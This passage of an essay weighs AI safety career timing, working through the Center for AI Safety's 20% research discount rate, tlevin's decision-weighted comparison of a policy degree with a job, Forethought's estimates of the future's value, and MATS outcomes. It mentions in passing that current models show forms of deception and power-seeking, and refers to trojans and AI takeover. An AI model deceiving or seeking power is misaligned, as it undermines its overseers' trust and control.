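*Should you do a PhD* suggests, with a lot of uncertainty, that people who drop out find it hard to get a second chance, but says that applicants can generally take as long as they want before starting. If so, a student who leaves because of a forecast that proves too early may lose the degree for good, while one who works before starting loses only some time. Someone choosing in December 2026 who worked for a year first would also see whether the forecasts for 2027 were right.

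## The Center for AI Safety's 20% research discount rate

The calculations so far treat every research year before arrival as equally valuable. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that does safety research and trains new researchers, commissioned models that drop this assumption. In them, a research year that starts next year is worth 20% less than one that starts today. The Center calls this the research discount rate. It justifies the rate mainly by the growth of the field, so most of the discount would apply even if everyone knew that AI was decades away.

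The 20% discount rate sets the date weight in the general formula at w(t) = 0.8^t. The weight halves about every three years, just as the survival probability does when the yearly chance of arrival is 20%. One research year now is worth about six research years eight years from now (1/0.8^8), roughly when a student halfway through university today would finish a PhD. A career of any length is worth at most about four and a half years of work at today's value.

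Someone who thinks research becomes 20% more valuable each year would trade a researcher-year now for only 0.23 researcher-years eight years from now (1/1.2^8). They would value a researcher who takes eight years to train about 26 times as highly as someone who applies the Center's 20% discount rate.

### The quality-adjusted research year

The models measure programmes in quality-adjusted research years, or QARYs. One QARY is 2,000 hours of work, done now, by a research scientist at peak productivity whose ability is average for machine learning. The topic has to be as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, which means making AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023) applies the models to four programmes for students. It calculates each participant's expected contribution over the 60 years from the start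 of the programme:

QARYs = ∫₀⁶⁰ (labour × scientist-equivalence × ability × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying in AI) dt

| Factor | Meaning | Values in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | Share of a full-time year spent on research | 1 for full-time work |
| Scientist-equivalence | Value of an hour's work in a given role | Scientist 1, professor 10, engineer 0.1, PhD student 0.1 |
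| Ability | Research ability relative to the machine-learning average | About 0.9 to 1.5 for students |
| Relevance | Value of the topic relative to adversarial robustness | From 0 to 100 in the examples |
| Productivity | Output relative to the person's own peak | About 0.5 midway through a PhD |
| Time discount | Value of the date relative to today | 0.8^t |
| Chance of staying in AI | Probability that the person has not left the field | Falls over time |

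A programme's benefit is the difference between what its participants would contribute with it and without it. The simplest example is a $200,000 programme for ten undergraduates who graduate in two years and work until year 60. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist. The programme leads them to study adversarial robustness instead of something irrelevant to safety, and every other factor is 1. Each student then contributes 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs, so the programme produces 11.6 QARYs, or 58 per $1M. Adding only the 20% discount would reduce this to 2.9 per $1M.

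### From 18,000 to 340

The Center's real scholarship scheme pays stipends to undergraduates who do safety research projects. It produces 28 QARYs on a budget of $50,000, or 560 per $1M, assuming the simple example's 1.16 QARYs per student. These figures imply about 24 students at roughly $2,000 each.

The next step replaces the 2% chance with estimates of how likely each student is to enter each role, which raises the result to 2,600. The weight of 10 on professors strongly affects this result, since a 5% chance of becoming a professor adds as much as a 50% chance of becoming a scientist. Adjusting for ability and relevance then raises the result to 18,000. Nearly all of this increase comes from moving the students to more relevant topics, since their average ability is about 1.

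The last step adds productivity, the chance of staying in AI and the time discount, and the result falls to 340. The same steps for all four programmes, in QARYs per $1M, are:

| Step | Atlas Fellowship | Summer course | Student group | Undergraduate stipends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost and number of participants | 15 | 190 | 520 | 560 |
| Adding roles | 39 | 270 | 470 | 2,600 |
| Adding ability and relevance | 340 | 1,000 | 2,800 | 18,000 |
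| Adding productivity, staying in AI and date | 4.7 | 19 | 140 | 340 |
| Size of the last fall | About 70-fold | About 50-fold | About 20-fold | About 50-fold |

Atlas was a ten-day programme for high-school students, who would wait longest before doing any research. The summer course and the stipends were for undergraduates. The student group is a composite of several groups at top universities. Discounting reduces its value least because it includes PhD students who are already doing research or soon will be.

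The last step combines three factors, and the Center gives no separate figure for each. The discount is probably the largest. A rough check is to apply the discount alone to someone who does a five-year PhD and works until year 60, using the Center's weights of 0.1 for a PhD student and 0.67 for the average graduate.

| Person today | Fall from the discount alone | Closest programme | Fall from all three factors |
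|---|---|---|---|
| High-school student, PhD from year 5 to year 10 | 81-fold | Atlas Fellowship | About 70-fold |
| Undergraduate, PhD from year 2 to year 7 | 44-fold | Undergraduate stipends | About 50-fold |
| PhD student with two years left | 19-fold | Student group | About 20-fold |

The match is partly luck, because few people will still be working in year 60 and the student group also includes undergraduates. If careers end in year 40, the discount alone reduces the undergraduate's value 27-fold, so a further factor of two must come from inexperience and leaving the field. The check still reproduces the order of the programmes. The high-school student is three years behind the undergraduate, and three years of discounting at 20% halves the value of all later work.

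Inexperience matters more over a short period. The Center modelled paying one exceptional scientist for a year, or one exceptional PhD student for five, to study trojans (hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off in a model). It assumed both had ten times the average ability and that the topic was ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. The scientist's year is worth 100 QARYs before the last step and 84 after it. The student's five years start at 50 QARYs. The discount reduces them to 30, and low productivity and the chance of leaving reduce them further to 8.7.

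### Students against professionals

The Center also modelled three programmes for people who already do research: a prize for detecting trojans, and a workshop and a social event at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. At a 20% discount rate, the prize produces 390 QARYs per $1M, the workshop 3,300 and the social event 29,000, all more than the best student programme. Their results fall only about 14-fold in the last step, because a working researcher who becomes interested in safety can act on that interest immediately.

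Some of these comparisons depend on the discount rate. Before the last step, the stipends produce 18,000 QARYs per $1M and the prize 5,500. After it, the stipends produce 340 and the prize 390. By the same rough check, the order reverses at a discount rate of about 18%. The workshop and the social lead the stipends even before the last step. The stipends rank first only at very low rates, probably because today's undergraduates will still be working after today's professionals have retired. Among the student programmes, the student group ranks first at very high rates and joint last at very low ones.

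These rankings are more useful for illustrating how the discount works than for deciding which programme to fund. The social's result implies that one event adds about half a QARY for each of its 300 or so guests, which is hard to believe. Most of the inputs were quick guesses by practitioners, which the Center's staff then adjusted, and the organisers of Atlas were too busy to check theirs. Switching between two plausible views about which topics matter can also change a student programme's result a thousandfold.

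### The case for 20%

New topics in machine learning often grow exponentially at first. Early on, a topic has few researchers, so good work is less likely to duplicate what someone else would have done and has more influence on where the field goes. The Center gives the example of mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the parts of an AI model do. It guesses that the field would now have 20% more researchers if it had begun a year earlier.

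Taken literally, the example supports a rate slightly below 20%. If starting a year earlier makes the field 1.2 times as large, starting a year later leaves it 1/1.2, or 83%, as large, which is a 17% discount. A 20% discount requires 25% growth, and the 30% discount that the Center also thinks is plausible requires 43%.

The example is also about people who start a field, whereas most trainees join an existing one. For them, the field's growth makes a later year less valuable only if each extra researcher adds less than the one before. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) gives both diminishing returns and the larger number of people who will work on these risks later as reasons to prefer earlier work. Both conditions are necessary, because an extra researcher would add the same amount in every year if returns didn't diminish or the field didn't grow.

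The discount therefore depends on how fast returns diminish. Suppose the value of a year's research rises with the logarithm of the number of researchers, *N*. An extra researcher then adds an amount proportional to 1/N, and a field growing at a yearly rate *g* has a discount rate of g/(1 + g). If the value rises with the square root of *N* instead, returns diminish more slowly and the discount rate is 1 − 1/√(1 + g).

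| Yearly growth of the field | Discount with logarithmic returns | Discount with square-root returns |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 5% |
| 20% | 17% | 9% |
| 40% | 29% | 15% |

In 2023 Todd guessed that the AI safety community was growing by at least 40% a year. The Center's 20% discount rate falls between the rates in the two columns if growth is 40%, but is too high by either column if growth is 20%.

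Growth of 25% a year also cannot last for the 60 years that the model covers, since it would multiply the field about 650,000 times. A discount rate that falls as growth slows would favour students. If the rate stayed at 20% for ten years and then fell to 5.6%, the yearly chance of arrival implied by Ord's 2038 median, the undergraduate in the rough check would be worth about twice as much as under a permanent 20% rate.

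The Center acknowledges that there is no consensus on its rate. One objection is that the most useful safety research may need more advanced models and better concepts, which will exist only later. The Center replies that powerful AI will probably come from deep learning, and in particular from large language models, so today's systems, which already show forms of deception and power-seeking, are useful small-scale examples. It also argues that tests and benchmarks should stay useful even if the design of AI systems changes. It accepts that some research will become more relevant as models improve, but thinks the growth of the field outweighs this.

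### Adding the chance of arrival

The Center mentions short timelines only briefly, as something that would push the rate up. If the 20% reflects growth and neglect alone, a planner has to include the chance of arrival separately. The general formula multiplies S(t) by w(t), so the yearly factors multiply too. A five-year median implies a yearly arrival chance of about 13%, which gives

(1 − 0.20) × (1 − 0.13) = 0.696

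Each year of delay then reduces the value of research by about 30%.

Raising the rate from 20% to 30% because AI may come soon already accounts for the chance of arrival. Applying the 13% as well would count that chance twice and make the yearly loss 39%. The table shows how much this changes the break-even gain, assuming no research during training and no fixed retirement date.

| What the planner includes | Yearly loss | 1-year delay | 2-year delay | 5-year delay |
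|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13% arrival chance only | 13% | 1.15 | 1.32 | 2.0 |
| 20% discount only | 20% | 1.25 | 1.56 | 3.1 |
| 20% discount and 13% arrival chance | 30% | 1.44 | 2.06 | 6.1 |
| 30% discount and 13% arrival chance | 39% | 1.64 | 2.70 | 11.9 |

The last two rows differ little for a one-year course, but for five years of training the required gain in one is almost double that in the other. Anyone considering a PhD therefore needs to know what the discount rate includes before using it.

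In *Broad Timelines*, Ord also treats neglect as a separate multiplier, which in some cases matters more than the chance that work comes too late. At the Center's rate, neglect matters much more. Five years of discounting at 20% a year leave a project with 33% of its value, while Ord's chance that the work comes too late would alone leave 80%. Applying both leaves 26%.

In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), Ord says that a five-year project might lose 20% or even 50% of its value because AI arrives first, but that a project with 10 or 100 times the impact would easily make up for this. With those losses alone, a project needs 1.25 to 2 times the impact to break even. Adding the Center's 20% discount rate over the five years raises this to between 3.8 and 6.1 times, which is still less than 10. However, Ord was thinking of things like new organisations, research fields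 and senior government careers, and a degree that multiplied someone's research output by six would be exceptional.

The field's neglect can also be counted twice. One reply to *Broad Timelines* lists neglect among several reasons why safety work has more leverage if AI arrives early. Anyone who gives early arrival extra weight because the field is still small has already included part of what the Center's 20% rate is meant to measure.

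### Is a year now worth three to ten later ones?

Todd made a similar argument in reply to Lawsen's post on PhDs. He expected that, if timelines are short, the AI safety community would still be growing by 10–20% a year or more when the danger comes. A year of community-building would then be 10–20% more valuable if done one year earlier, and a year of work now would be worth 3 to 10 times as much as one in ten years.

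Those growth rates give a smaller range, from a 2.6-fold increase over ten years at 10% to a 6.2-fold increase at 20%. A tenfold increase requires about 26% a year. Todd's upper figure makes more sense if growth starts at the 40% Todd estimated for 2023. If growth falls steadily from 40% to between 10% and 20% over the decade, a researcher-year at the start is worth about 9 to 14 times as much as one at the end. The Center's constant 20% discount gives a ratio of 9.3 over the same period.

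This compounding applies most directly to work that recruits people. A new recruit can bring in others, so starting earlier makes the whole field larger. A paper on a narrow technical problem has no such effect unless it attracts people to the topic. For direct research, Todd instead pointed out that some steps have to wait for others. Ten people working for ten years can achieve far more than a hundred people working for one year, even though the total researcher-years are the same.

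Lawsen accepted that neglect belonged in the model but thought that it also omitted factors that make later work more valuable. Researchers working just before arrival can have a much clearer picture of what the AI will look like. Experienced researchers may also become more valuable as the field grows, because most newcomers are junior and need direction. This favours slow training if it produces people who can lead others. Someone who finishes a PhD in 2033 would join a more crowded field but have more junior researchers to supervise.

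### When later work is worth more

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord (2014) had already explained why the value of work on existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or long-term potential, might rise or fall over time. Ord calls the main reason to wait nearsightedness, because the further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what would help. Someone who spends a decade on AI safety might find that they chose the wrong problem or that mainstream researchers would have solved it anyway. Later researchers may also have tools that make the same work much easier.

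Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. A survey at the time put the median date for roughly human-level AI at 2040, or 2050 among the most prominent researchers, which seemed to leave 25 to 35 years. A tenfold difference over that period means that research becomes 7–10% more valuable for each year it is delayed. This is a negative discount rate, much smaller in magnitude than the 20% a year in the Center's illustration.

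Other kinds of work are better done early. If a movement is heading the wrong way, changing direction sooner wastes less effort. Ord's example of self-improvement is a university degree, which is more useful at the start of a career because there are more years to use it. An hour spent growing a movement early on might produce a hundred hours of work later, although growing too fast could change the movement's values or make it more likely to collapse. Ord guessed that work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much if done early.

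The last reason is serial depth, the number of stages that must follow one another. Builders can't start the second floor of a skyscraper before finishing the first, however many builders there are. Similarly, if a safety method needs three stages of two years each, work must begin at least six years before arrival to finish in time. This effect underlies Todd's comparison of ten people with a hundred, but Ord was less certain of it than of anything else on the list. The business examples Ord knew suggested starting a couple of years ahead at most, which would not justify a 20% discount over a whole decade.

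Ord concluded that people should spend roughly the next ten years mostly on direction, self-improvement and growth, and do more of the research on specific risks after that. He allowed for some early research to find out whether a risk was real and to give the subject academic credibility. Commenters in 2014 wanted more early research. One argued that interesting research attracts people who want to do research, while talking about research attracts people who like to talk. Another pointed out that if AI might arrive in either 10 or 50 years, and most safety research would happen after year 20, a researcher who started immediately would make a larger relative contribution if AI arrived in 10 years.

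In January 2026 Toby Tremlett brought the essay back to the front of the Effective Altruism Forum and asked whether people had divided their efforts well since 2014. A poll asked readers whether they agreed that they should have invested more in community growth over the decade, at the expense of research. One commenter, Mjreard, leaned towards agreeing, because the community still lacked the talent and power that big problems demand and had several times drained resources from projects that were helping it grow. But Mjreard was reluctant to be very confident, given how successful the decade had been. Ulf Graf thought it might have been worth investing in growth as the School for Moral Ambition does, and credited that organisation with making Harvard students consider meaningful careers over highly paid ones. Clara Torres Latorre's answer depended largely on a belief that people worried about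 short AI timelines have too much influence on the discussion. A few comments can't show what a different division of effort would have achieved, and the poll was about effective altruism as a whole, not AI safety.

The ten years that Ord set aside for preparation ended in 2024, and nearsightedness is a weaker reason to wait now that the most likely kind of powerful AI is better known. If AI arrives in 2028, today's models are probably a good guide to it, and delaying research would gain little. If it arrives in the late 2030s, they may be a poor guide. Ord points out in *Broad Timelines* that large language models did not exist nine years before the essay appeared. The date weight for a research year in 2033 depends on when AI arrives. It is zero if AI arrived in 2028, but if AI is still several years away, the work may be better aimed than anything a researcher could do today. A constant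 20% discount gives that year the same weight in both cases, so only the survival probability accounts for the difference.

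## A two-year master's degree weighted by when decisions matter

A planner can also weight each period by how much the decisions made in it will shape the outcome, instead of treating work after arrival as worthless. *Timelines to what?* (tlevin, 2026) does this for a master's degree in public policy. The example assumes that the student enrols in January 2027, graduates in December 2028 and has no impact in between. From then through 2036, they have 40% more impact each year than if they had gone straight into an entry-level policy job. The boost then disappears because the rest of their CV will matter more. Yearly impact is otherwise constant.

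tlevin compares the degree with the job four times, changing only the weights. The results are a tie, a narrow win for the degree, a clearer win and a heavy loss.

### From a deadline to a spread of decisions

The first comparison assumes that transformative AI arrives at its median date, which tlevin sets at the end of 2033 for illustration. Starting work immediately gives seven years of work before arrival. Taking the degree first leaves five, each worth 1.4 ordinary years, which also comes to seven.

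A 40% boost makes up for missing 2027 and 2028 only if those two years hold less than two-sevenths (about 29%) of the total weight up to the end of 2036. If arrival is fixed at the end of 2033, the two years hold exactly two-sevenths.

The second comparison uses a spread of arrival dates instead of the median, and the degree barely wins. With a constant yearly chance of arrival and the same seven-year median, the two options are still almost exactly equal, but the degree is 5% ahead with Ord's 12-year median and 5% behind with a five-year median. The cut-off in 2036 limits what the student can gain. They lose two years of work if AI arrives at the end of 2028, but gain the equivalent of only 1.2 years if it arrives any time after 2036.

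The third comparison spreads important decisions over time instead of assuming a deadline. tlevin thinks some of the decisions that matter most for AI's effect on the future have probably been made already. Others will come shortly before or after developers build an AI that could cause human extinction. If humanity avoids extinction, it will still have to decide how to use AI to improve, secure or expand civilisation. Decision importance is the share of these decisions' total importance that falls in each period.

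tlevin takes the shares from a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt, whose views on AI timelines tlevin largely adopts. Greenblatt endorsed something like 15% before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% after 2036. These dates are noticeably later than Greenblatt's forecasts of what AI will be able to do, which gave a 25% chance of full automation of AI research and development by September 2028 and 50% by March 2031.

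Without the degree, the person is at work for 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 points of decision importance before 2037. With it, they miss the first 15 points, but their work during the next 45 is worth 1.4 times as much, for a total of 63, or 5% more. The 40 points after 2036 are worth the same either way.

### Counting early scenarios three times

tlevin then adds scenario leverage: decisions before 2029 count three times as much as those in 2029–2036, and decisions after 2036 count a third as much. The weights become 45, 25, 20 and 13.3, or 44%, 24%, 19% and 13% after rescaling to add up to 100%. tlevin calls this the DIAL distribution, for "decision importance, adjusted for leverage".

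| Weights | 2027–2028 | 2029–2032 | 2033–2036 | Total without the degree | Total with the degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision importance | 15 | 25 | 20 | 60 | 63 |
| Adjusted for leverage | 44 | 24 | 19 | 87 | 60 |

With this weighting, the degree is worth almost a third less than starting work immediately. tlevin compares the choice to fighting a fire, where it is better to arrive immediately with a weaker hose than later with a stronger one.

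The reversal is due entirely to the threefold multiplier. The lower weight on decisions after 2036 changes the percentages but not the choice, because the boost from the degree has ended by then. If *m* is the multiplier on the years before 2029, the person who skips the degree has 15m + 45 points and the graduate has 63. The totals are equal when *m* is 1.2, and any higher multiplier makes the job the better choice. The break-even gain is 15m + 45 divided by the 45 points left after graduation, or 1 + m/3.

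| Multiplier on decisions before 2029 | Break-even gain from the degree |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.33 |
| 1.2 | 1.40 |
| 2 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 2.67 |

With tlevin's weights, the degree would therefore have to double the person's later impact. But there is little evidence for the multiplier of three. tlevin adapted the multipliers from the median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey at Coefficient Giving, a grantmaking organisation, and says they may be completely wrong. tlevin also thinks the arguments for larger ratios are about as good as those for smaller ones. That is a reason not to adjust the multipliers in either direction, but they are still too uncertain to rule out 1.2 instead of 3.

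The 15% is almost as uncertain. If 3 points moved from the period after 2036 to the period before 2029, the degree would only tie, even without any leverage. But some of the 15% may fall before the course begins in January 2027, and the student would not miss that part. About a fifth of the time between tlevin's June 2026 post and the end of 2028 comes before the course. If the importance is spread evenly over that time, the multiplier that produces a tie rises from 1.2 to about 1.5, and the break-even gain with a multiplier of three falls from 2.0 to about 1.8.

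Newer forecasts would probably put much more weight on the early period. tlevin gives a chance of about 27% that AI research is fully automated by the end of 2028, and places 15% of decision importance in that period. Lifland and colleagues now give a 35–65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028. If the early share of decision importance rises in proportion to the forecast probability, a 50% chance puts about 28% of it before 2029. The degree would then have to raise later impact by about 70% even if early decisions get no extra leverage, and more than triple it if they count three times as much. The early share need not rise in proportion, since faster progress might also bring more important decisions in the 2030s. But someone who accepts the November forecasts can't use the June weights to justify a 40% boost.

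### From policy work to research

The method works for research, but three of the assumptions need checking. The first is the 40%, an illustrative figure that happens to make the first comparison an exact tie. A student would need their own estimate for a research degree.

The second assumption is that early work affects only early decisions. That is reasonable for an official, who usually has to be in the job when a decision comes up in order to influence it. But a research result from 2027 can still inform a decision in 2031, so a year of research should count in every scenario in which the key decisions come after it, just as it counts towards any later arrival date in the general formula.

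The table reworks tlevin's example on that basis, assuming that the key decisions come, on average, halfway through each period. It counts research up to the end of 2036, after which the two options are equal.

| When the key decisions come | Decision importance | Weight with leverage | Years of research by then, without the degree | With the degree, in ordinary years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2028 | 15 | 45 | 1 | 0 |
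| 2029–2032 | 25 | 25 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 2033–2036 | 20 | 20 | 8 | 8.4 |
| After 2036 | 40 | 13.3 | 10 | 11.2 |

Using decision importance alone, the degree is slightly better than starting at once, with 6.9 expected years against 6.8. With leverage, it is worse, with 3.7 against 4.2, and its break-even gain is about 1.6 instead of 2.0. A researcher loses less than an official by missing 2027 and 2028 because, in the earliest scenarios, a researcher who starts at once has had only about a year to produce anything. But the weight on decisions after 2036 now affects the choice, since those scenarios provide most of the degree's advantage. Reducing that weight by a quarter makes the degree worse than starting at once, even with no extra weight on early decisions.

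The third assumption is that the boost ends in 2036. That is reasonable for a credential that helps someone get a first job, but research skills may last longer. Suppose the 40% boost never fades and decisions in the last period come, on average, at the end of 2046. Then the degree is worth as much as skipping it, even with tlevin's leverage weights. A student who expects lasting gains in skill can therefore rationally choose the degree while accepting that early work has three times the leverage.

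In a footnote, tlevin distinguishes taking a master's from doing research aimed at long timelines. The degree is fairly flexible because it is useful in whatever situation follows if the most important decisions aren't made in 2027 or 2028, and the student can still choose a research topic after graduating. Research designed for the late 2030s also requires guessing what AI development will look like then, so starting early on a speculative topic may help little.

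### Why work might matter more if AI comes early

In reply to Ord's essay on broad timelines, Greenblatt agreed with many of its points but thought that most people, or at least most of the available skilled labour, should focus on short timelines. tlevin takes from Greenblatt the arguments that work aimed at short timelines has more leverage. One is that the problem should become less neglected over time, as more people, including world leaders, take it up and existing projects have time to succeed. Another is that if AI arrives soon, researchers probably already know which companies and countries will build it, which methods they will use and which politicians will be in charge.

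Greenblatt also suggests that people may think better about a problem that is close and concrete. In Wiblin's interview, Ord conceded that work on short timelines is more concrete and more neglected, and that it helps when society is least prepared, but he disagreed with telling everyone to do it.

Neglect can account for most of tlevin's adjustment. Applying only the Center for AI Safety's 20% yearly discount to the June weights gives a break-even gain of about 1.9.

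Greenblatt's remaining argument is that short timelines are riskier, and that most kinds of work have more leverage when the risk is higher. Greenblatt notes that this depends on how large the risk is and which kinds of work are most useful. To see why the size of the risk matters, suppose a year of work always raises the odds of avoiding disaster by the same small percentage. If the probability of disaster is *p*, the work reduces it by an amount proportional to p(1 − p), which is largest when *p* is 50% and shrinks towards zero as *p* approaches 0% or 100%.

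| Risk if AI comes early | Risk if AI comes late | Leverage of early work relative to late work |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 3.4 |
| 60% | 30% | 1.1 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.2 |

Early arrival is riskier in every row, but only the first row gives a multiplier close to tlevin's. In the last row, a year of work reduces the risk five times as much if AI comes late, because almost nothing can prevent disaster if it comes early. In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney lists reasons for focusing on short timelines and reasons for focusing on long ones. People who think the overall risk is low should expect much of it to come from unusually short timelines, and so have reason to work on those. People who think disaster is very likely may do better to prepare for longer timelines, where success is more plausible.

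Greenblatt also expects work aimed at short timelines to remain useful if AI takes longer, and thinks work aimed at long timelines transfers less well to short ones. This is a good reason for a researcher choosing between projects to start with the urgent one. It is a weaker reason to skip training, because a general skill learned for the long term is also useful on short timelines if the person finishes learning it in time. Delaney raises the related difficulty that many people in AI safety are still junior and would have more influence if AI came later. The productivity ramp already accounts for this, so a planner who includes the ramp should not also lower the early multiplier for the same reason.

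Greenblatt also claimed that work aimed at short timelines generally does little harm if AI takes longer to arrive. A commenter doubted this, arguing that AI companies such as Anthropic have used the possibility of early arrival to justify moving to the front of the field, and have then pushed the field forward. This objection applies mainly to jobs that make AI more capable, and much less to the decision of when to start studying how to control it.

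### How much the future is worth if the work succeeds

Reducing a risk is worth more if the future it protects is better. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note from January, argues that people who favour short timelines often leave this out. It compares scenarios in which AI research and development becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. The value of preventing an AI takeover in each is then

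reduction in the risk of takeover × value of the future without a takeover

The note measures the second term by the chance of a future close to the best possible one. Each of its two authors estimated four probabilities and multiplied them together. Each probability is conditional on everything earlier in the list having gone well. The table gives both authors' estimates, in the same order throughout.

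| Probability of | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding control of the world by fewer than 20 people | 76%, 80.1% | 80%, 86.5% | 75%, 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes, such as war and pandemics | 97%, 98.5% | 96%, 97% | 95%, 95.5% |
| Enough people with good enough values having power | 57%, 16.0% | 65%, 19.5% | 55%, 13.7% |
| Those people reflecting well and reaching good bargains | 50%, 34.5% | 55%, 41.6% | 40%, 40.1% |
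| Value of the future | 0.21, 0.044 | 0.27, 0.068 | 0.14, 0.043 |

The two authors differ about fivefold on how good the future is likely to be if AI research is automated by 2027, but both give the highest value for the 2035 date. Their 2035 figures are 1.29 and 1.54 times their 2027 figures, which the note summarises as 30–50% more value under medium timelines than under short ones.

Early arrival does worse partly because AI may then improve very quickly, which could let a small group seize power and would give institutions little time to respond. Late arrival does worse mainly because authoritarian governments, particularly China's, are more likely to control the technology. The first author's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to 0.157, not 0.14 as the note states, so the advantage of 2035 over 2045 on that author's numbers is about 75%, not the reported 93%.

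More than four-fifths of the gap between 2027 and 2035 comes from the third and fourth probabilities, which concern people's values and how well people reflect. These are the hardest to estimate, and the authors call their reasoning for them "illegible guesses". Forethought says that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put the highest value on short timelines. It considers it more important to include the value of the future than to rely on these particular estimates.

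Even taken at face value, a 30–50% difference isn't enough to justify tlevin's degree. tlevin's arguments for leverage are about how much a year of work reduces the risks, so the two adjustments can be combined. Dividing the threefold multiplier by 1.29 or 1.54 gives an early multiplier of 2.3 or 1.9, both above the 1.2 at which the degree breaks even. The break-even gain in the policy example falls from 2.0 to between 1.6 and 1.8.

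The difference is large enough to decide closer cases. Without it, the job is the better choice if a year of work reduces risk more than 1.2 times as much when AI comes early as when it comes late. Including it raises that threshold to between 1.55 and 1.85. These thresholds are probably too high, since tlevin's comparison period runs from 2029 to 2036 and the future may be less valuable if AI comes in 2030 than if it comes in 2035.

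### People ready now, funders and different goals

Forethought advises people who already understand the field and can start work immediately to focus on short timelines. It finds it plausible that, for them, the greater reduction in risk outweighs the lower value of the future. It advises funders to focus on longer timelines, because if AI research is automated in 2027, new projects will have little time to spend tens of billions of dollars or train the staff they need. Automation around 2035 would give funders more time, and perhaps a period in which they could pay for large numbers of automated researchers that humans can still control.

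The note puts the effective altruism community's past growth at 10–25% a year. At that rate, it would be two to six times as large after eight years. As resources grow, a single researcher's extra year may matter less, but a funder who can invest money and spend it later may achieve more in total.

In the May interview with 80,000 Hours, Todd gave METR as an example of the shortage of people. It had about 30 potentially valuable projects but enough staff to start only one or two each quarter (Qureshi, 2026, *Benjamin Todd on why we're updating our career advice*). Todd mentioned this as a reason to donate, which suggests that money can relieve part of the shortage. But turning money into capable staff takes time, so donations do less if AI arrives in 2027.

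The answer also depends on the goal of the work. Some people want to improve the future if humans keep control, for example by preventing AI-assisted coups or helping societies reason better. The value of that work depends on the chance of avoiding an AI takeover. Forethought thinks this chance is higher on longer timelines, because more people will have worked on the problem and AI will probably improve more gradually. Forethought is unsure whether such work achieves more if AI comes late, because people in AI safety currently have close ties to the leading companies and could lose that influence if governments take over the projects or China moves ahead. For this work, it tentatively recommends planning for AI to arrive around 2045.

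Greenblatt called this the most persuasive argument against focusing on short timelines. The argument holds only if a large share of people should work on improving the future in ways beyond preventing a takeover, and if such work has more leverage when AI comes late. Greenblatt accepted neither claim but was very uncertain about both. For someone who accepts both and wants to do such work, tlevin's early multiplier could fall below 1, and the 40% boost from the degree would then be more than enough to justify it.

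A student choosing between a degree and an entry-level job is in neither of Forethought's first two groups. They have no fortune to invest, and in 2027 they may not yet be able to do the high-leverage work. tlevin's example assumes that they can, since it gives a beginner the same impact in 2027 as in later years. If a beginner instead has only a fraction *f* of that impact in the first two years, and nothing else changes, the early period is worth 45*f* points instead of 45, and the job is better only if *f* is above 0.4. A beginner who takes most of those two years to become useful would do better with the degree, even with the full threefold multiplier.

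## How soon training produces working researchers

Whether a degree is worth taking can depend on how much a beginner produces in the first two years, but hardly anyone has measured this. Most of the evidence comes from short programmes that ask former participants what they are doing now. The best documented is MATS, a fellowship that pairs new safety researchers with experienced mentors.

### From application to first results

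MATS has had 631 participants since late 2021, according to its *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*. Participants spend 12 weeks in Berkeley or London with a stipend, housing and money for computing, and can then apply for 6 to 12 more months of funded research. MATS (2026) told applicants in January that about three-quarters continue into this extension.

Getting in also takes time. Applications for summer 2026 closed on 18 January, offers went out between mid-March and early April, and the programme ran from June to August. The extension typically begins about two weeks later, according to MATS's *Summer 2025*. An applicant therefore waited more than four months to start, and will finish the extension 14 to 20 months after applying. Someone who misses a deadline may lose another half-year, because such programmes admit people only once or twice a year (Larkin 2026, *AI Research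 & AI Safety Programs Map*). If the median arrival date is five years away, waiting half a year reduces a career's expected value by about 7%.

Fellows start research during the programme, usually on a project they plan with their mentor in the first weeks, but twelve weeks is rarely enough to finish it. When MATS asked people who took the extension in 2024 why they had stayed, almost all said they had only begun to build momentum in the main programme (then ten weeks long) and were far from publishable results.

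A survey that MATS ran in the third quarter of 2025 gives some idea of how long those results take. The table groups 106 alumni by the last programme they attended, counting each extension as part of the main programme before it. The times are approximate.

| Last programme | Time since it began | Respondents | Any publication since | Paper at a top conference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | 3 months | 33 | 36% | 18% |
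| Early 2025 | 8 months | 30 | 73% | 30% |
| Summer 2024 | 14 months | 23 | 74% | 43% |
| Early 2024 | 20 months | 10 | 100% | 70% |
| Summer 2023 | 26 months | 10 | 70% | 30% |

Most respondents had published something within about eight months of starting, while papers at top conferences took longer. The oldest group doesn't fit this pattern, but it has only ten people. Alumni who had done well were probably more likely to respond. The figures also can't show how quickly researchers become more productive, because the share who have ever published rises with time even if nobody gets faster, and conferences take months to review a paper.

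A grantmaker whose team funds MATS and similar programmes says that many people, including some university students, go from first getting involved to doing useful work in less than a year. That is consistent with the survey, although the grantmaker gives no count. In 2025, an adviser to university AI safety groups recommended concentrating on graduate students and skilled researchers who could make a meaningful difference within two to three years. The adviser based that deadline on how soon AI was expected to replace human researchers, not on how long people take to learn. One reader objected that undergraduates often look more promising over two years, since people with little experience have produced some of the best work in the field.

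### Other fellowships and the PhD

Training fellowships commonly last three months. GovAI, a research centre for AI governance, gives its fellows that long for one supervised project. Its fellowships take both people early in their careers and established professionals who are new to the field, according to GovAI's *Winter Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* (2025). The next winter's fellows worked from January to April, according to its *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026). Both wrap-ups cover the fellows' projects, so they don't show how soon a fellow gets a research job.

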